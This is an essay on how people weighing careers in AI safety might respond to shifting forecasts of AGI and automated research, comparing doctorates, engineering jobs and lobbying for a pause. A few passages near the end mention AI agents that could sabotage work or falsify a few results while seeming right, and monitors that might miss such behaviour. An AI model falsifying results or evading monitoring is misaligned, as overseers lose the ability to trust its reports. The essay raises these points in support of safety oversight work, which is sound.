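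Jurkovic concluded that people should do only what has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest, and that they should skip preparatory steps where they can. Someone who plans to spend a year at an unrelated machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at a leading AI company should consider applying to the leading company directly. He advised people to join the few organisations that will influence the outcome, and to write down what they intend to do by the end of each year. Researchers elsewhere should multiply the importance of their work by the chance that an AI company will use it. By that rule, a method with a 60% chance of adoption is worth more than one that is ten times as important but has a 5% chance.

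Jurkovic then moved the date twice. In February 2026 he put his median at the end of 2029, because his forecasts for 2025 had been a little too high and AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, he moved it back to about the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Anyone who had planned to leave technical work a year after his median would have changed their leaving date from 2028 to 2030 and back in less than two years.

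The sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), is about superintelligence, which Jurkovic thinks could have a median date of early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that avoiding catastrophe may then require a pause, or at least aggressive "pacing" (deliberately slower development), within 6 to 12 months. His advice depends on who is asking:

- People without technical skills should press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or executive order. They should lobby the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.
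- Technical researchers outside the companies should build the measurements that a pause would need, such as how much research AI does and what companies use their computing power for. They could also investigate incidents and misaligned behaviour from inside the companies.
- Company staff should give those researchers access and time.
- Some people should still work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers.

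After the February revision, Jurkovic wrote that he still endorsed his recommendations. The sequel keeps the advice to hurry and to do only what can't wait for AGI. It also keeps some of the concern with early automated researchers. In 2024 he had written that humanity's main priority before automation was to find safe ways to hand research over to agents.

The ranking of jobs has changed, though. In 2024, preparing for a pause was a secondary aim, and he doubted that outsiders without money, status or connections would have much leverage. It is now the first priority, and outsiders are expected to do much of the work. His advice on how to choose a job has therefore held up better than his recommendations of particular jobs. Still, people who joined an AI company in 2025 on his recommendation lost little, since the plan in the sequel depends on cooperative staff at those companies.

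The advice also held when the expected date of AGI moved from 2027 to 2029 and back, but this was a mild test because both dates are close enough to make a long training period look unattractive. The harder question is whether it would still be good advice if AGI came in 2038.

### A range of three to a hundred years

In an interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He treats its arrival as the deadline for alignment. He could not rule out that it would come within nine months, though he thought this less likely. His essay *Broad Timelines* gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. The newsletter raises the question of whether people should therefore rush or build up their abilities first.

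His numbers give a rough estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives during the student's doctorate. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below his range, there is a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 50% chance that it arrives within about twelve. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 25% for the five years of a doctorate. So even a student who thinks transformative AI is probably more than a decade away should see a sizeable risk that it arrives before she graduates.

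A reader of Ord's essay objected that milestones such as AI that "could take over from humanity" are vague, and that people will argue for years about whether AI has reached them. Career choices raise a further problem because they depend on when a researcher's own work stops helping. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI has taken over AI research from the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, but a programmer's main skill could lose most of its value well before either.

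A community can cover a range this wide with the portfolio Ord recommends, and individual researchers don't need to divide their own time in the same proportions. They can consider which part of the portfolio has the greater shortage of people like them. But researchers who read the same reports may all switch at once. After METR's study, for example, most might leave slow projects in the same month, leaving few people on them if progress then stalled.

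People disagree about which work the field neglects. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic thinks most people without technical skills are neglecting plans that produce results within 6 to 12 months. Both could be right if the field has many plans that mature in, say, 2030, which are too short-term for Tsvi and too slow for Jurkovic.

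### What career advisers now recommend

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, favours acting quickly. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez says she used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should switch to AI safety. She now asks anyone who might be able to switch to make a plan this week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

She repeats a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. If only a year is left and switching takes three months, a person has nine useful months, and hesitating for one month loses more than 10% of what they could still do. If ten years are left, they have 117 useful months, and a month's hesitation loses less than 1%.

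The percentages exaggerate the difference, because she loses one month of work in both cases. Losing the month is worse in the one-year case only if a month's work does more good there. That could be true if few people are doing the work that can still be finished, but it needs a separate argument.

Rodriguez also says that many AI safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that there is money waiting for good projects. Yet she reports that applicants may hear nothing back, and that advisers find a fair number of people drop out once they see how much work a switch takes. The organisations want people who already understand the field and can work without much direction, so a beginner may still not find a job quickly despite the shortage. This evidence is testimony from someone who is urging people to apply, and she discloses that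 Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she mentions.

The assessment jobs that Jurkovic favours may be especially scarce, so large numbers of engineers can't all take this advice in the same year. Mother Jones reports that, by Anthropic's account, six people from METR are getting much the same access to its offices and research staff as employees have. Such access depends on company policy.

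### A student choosing between a doctorate and a job

Suppose a student has offers of a five-year doctorate and a research job at an organisation that tests AI models. A year in the job contributes 1 unit of work to the field, and a year of the doctorate contributes half a unit because she spends much of it learning. After graduating, she produces either 1.5 or 2 times as much per year as someone who spent those years in the job. Automation ends the value of her work after either two years or ten. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the choice depends on how much the doctorate increases her later output and how soon automation arrives.

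| Plan | Automation in 2 years | In 10 years, graduates 1.5 times as productive | In 10 years, graduates twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate now | 1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Job throughout | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Job for two years, then doctorate | 2 | 9 | 10.5 |

If automation will take either two years or ten, a researcher has no reason to start a doctorate now that would make her 1.5 times as productive, because taking a job first does at least as well in either case. If the doctorate would make her twice as productive, starting it now gains 2 units over taking the job first in the ten-year case and loses 1 in the two-year case. She should then take the job first only if she thinks the two-year case is more than two thirds likely. If a year's work is worth twice as much in the two-year case, that threshold falls to 50%.

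Taking the job and reconsidering after two years gives the best result in the two-year case and at least 84% of the best result in the other two. It also lets her decide about the doctorate when she knows more about AI and herself.

But she may not get the job. New graduates often lack the experience that Rodriguez says employers want, and a year of unsuccessful applications produces less than a year of a doctorate. So she should apply for both. If she is accepted only for the doctorate, she can look for a supervisor who allows projects of a few months on current AI systems, so that her first year is useful even if she never reaches a third. She should write some of the code herself, since people who leave it all to an AI assistant tend to learn less.

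### An engineer whose main skill is implementation

An engineer's coding skills may lose their value long before AI can do whole research projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but only if the tasks are cheap and easy to check and require few new ideas. It puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. Naam's figures from real work suggest slower progress, but an engineer who relies on them would still need coding to stay difficult for a decade.

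Suppose a researcher spends 80% of her week writing code and 20% deciding whether the results can be trusted. If AI agents cut her coding time to a quarter of what it was, the same output takes 40% of a week, and half of that time goes into judging results. If they cut it to a sixteenth, judging takes up 80% of the time needed for that output, so her job changes from mostly coding to mostly judging results, even if her title stays the same.

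If research as a whole becomes automated in two years, someone choosing a career in alignment has little time to retrain, since a degree in alignment theory would take the whole two years. They can do the most good with the skills they already have, for example by building the measurements that Jurkovic wants or securing the computers that agents run on. If automation takes ten years, they have time to learn to design and judge experiments, and will need to, because fast coding alone will be of little use for much of the decade.

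In both cases she does reasonably well by staying in an engineering team and taking on the tasks that are hardest to check. She could investigate why an agent's experiment gave a suspicious result, or work out how a monitoring system might miss something. She can start next week and keep her salary. Specialising further in writing well-specified code quickly would serve her badly in both cases.

### A senior researcher with a long agenda

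A senior researcher's group won't finish its five-year agenda if automation comes in two years. Her most useful assets will then be her ability to tell good research from bad and the willingness of companies and regulators to listen to her. She could use them to define what automated researchers should aim for, or to examine the evidence that a company's model is safe.

If automation takes ten years, the people she trains may matter more than her own papers. Suppose she takes on two doctoral students a year, and the two who start in autumn 2027 graduate in 2032. Each then has about four years of research before automation. If she takes nobody that year, and those two would otherwise have left the field, the field loses about eight researcher-years. If automation takes two years, the field loses almost nothing, because automation arrives before they graduate.

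She can combine the two more easily than the student can. Assessing evidence draws on knowledge she already has, so a day or two a week may be enough to contribute something useful. She can keep taking students but tell them that the period after graduation is uncertain. She can also divide her agenda into stages of a few months, each producing a result that others could use even if the next stage never happened.

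*Enough about AI timelines* describes a risk of dropping the agenda altogether. People give up projects that could work but might not reach their peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. By Ord's discount, a 50% chance of coming too late only halves the value of her project, so a replacement must be worth more than that remaining half, even after the months lost to searching. Quick projects that meet this standard may be hard to find.

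### When to leave technical safety work

In Jurkovic's 2024 scenario, people leave technical work gradually. Toward the end, they mostly give a second opinion when groups of agents get stuck, until they have nothing left to add. In a comment written before the sequel, Jurkovic suggested treating any project that takes several months as probably one of the last before AI automates that kind of work. Someone who takes this seriously would no longer choose projects as preparation for later ones.

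A researcher can watch for signs that her contribution is shrinking instead of relying on a date. She could record each time she overrules an agent about an experiment and later check who was right. If she was right in 14 of 20 cases, she is probably still improving the work, although someone guessing at random would do at least as well about 6% of the time. If she is right only about half the time over a much longer list, her corrections no longer help on average.

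Even then, leaving could be a mistake. If nobody knows whether the agents are honest, a less capable person whom others trust may be needed to check for sabotage. Her record on ordinary disagreements would provide little evidence about the agents' honesty, because a dishonest agent could be right about everything except the few results it falsified.

An alignment researcher also has a reason to leave before her technical work loses its value, because the jobs she might move to have deadlines too. Zabel calculates that if she waits to join a campaign for a pause until four months are left, she will have only one useful month. Company employees who want to influence their employer face a deadline even if they stay in their jobs, since Rodriguez warns that their voice matters only until AI can do their work.

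Some technical researchers should probably stay in technical work, such as those who are unusually good at making automated researchers safe but would be average lobbyists.

### Whether anyone can time a career

Jurkovic's revisions are a good reason not to time a career around AI forecasts at all. His median moved by two years and then back in less time than a master's degree and a job search can take. *Enough about AI timelines* adds that forecasts are rarely stated in terms of what people can do, and that people often respond to them badly. On this view, people should find work that they are good at and that seems important, then stay with it long enough to achieve something.

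A student who ignores every forecast and starts a doctorate is still betting that there will be useful work for her in 2032, and an engineer who carries on as before is betting that her skill will keep its value. These may be good bets, but they depend on when AI automates the work just as much as a decision to leave does.

The argument against timing career moves is strongest against setting a date, such as leaving research in June 2028. It is much weaker against comparing how badly each option could turn out. The student's job offer, for example, is worth something whether automation takes two years or ten. Evaluating an option that does well in only one of those cases requires judging how likely that case is, and a wide range like Ord's is a better basis for that judgment than the latest median.

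Uncertainty can also keep people from deciding anything. Rodriguez describes Calum Best, who took two years to move from global health to AI safety because the decision felt so big. He recommends starting with one application, one conversation or an evening of reading. Each takes a few hours, and someone who dislikes what they learn can keep their current job.
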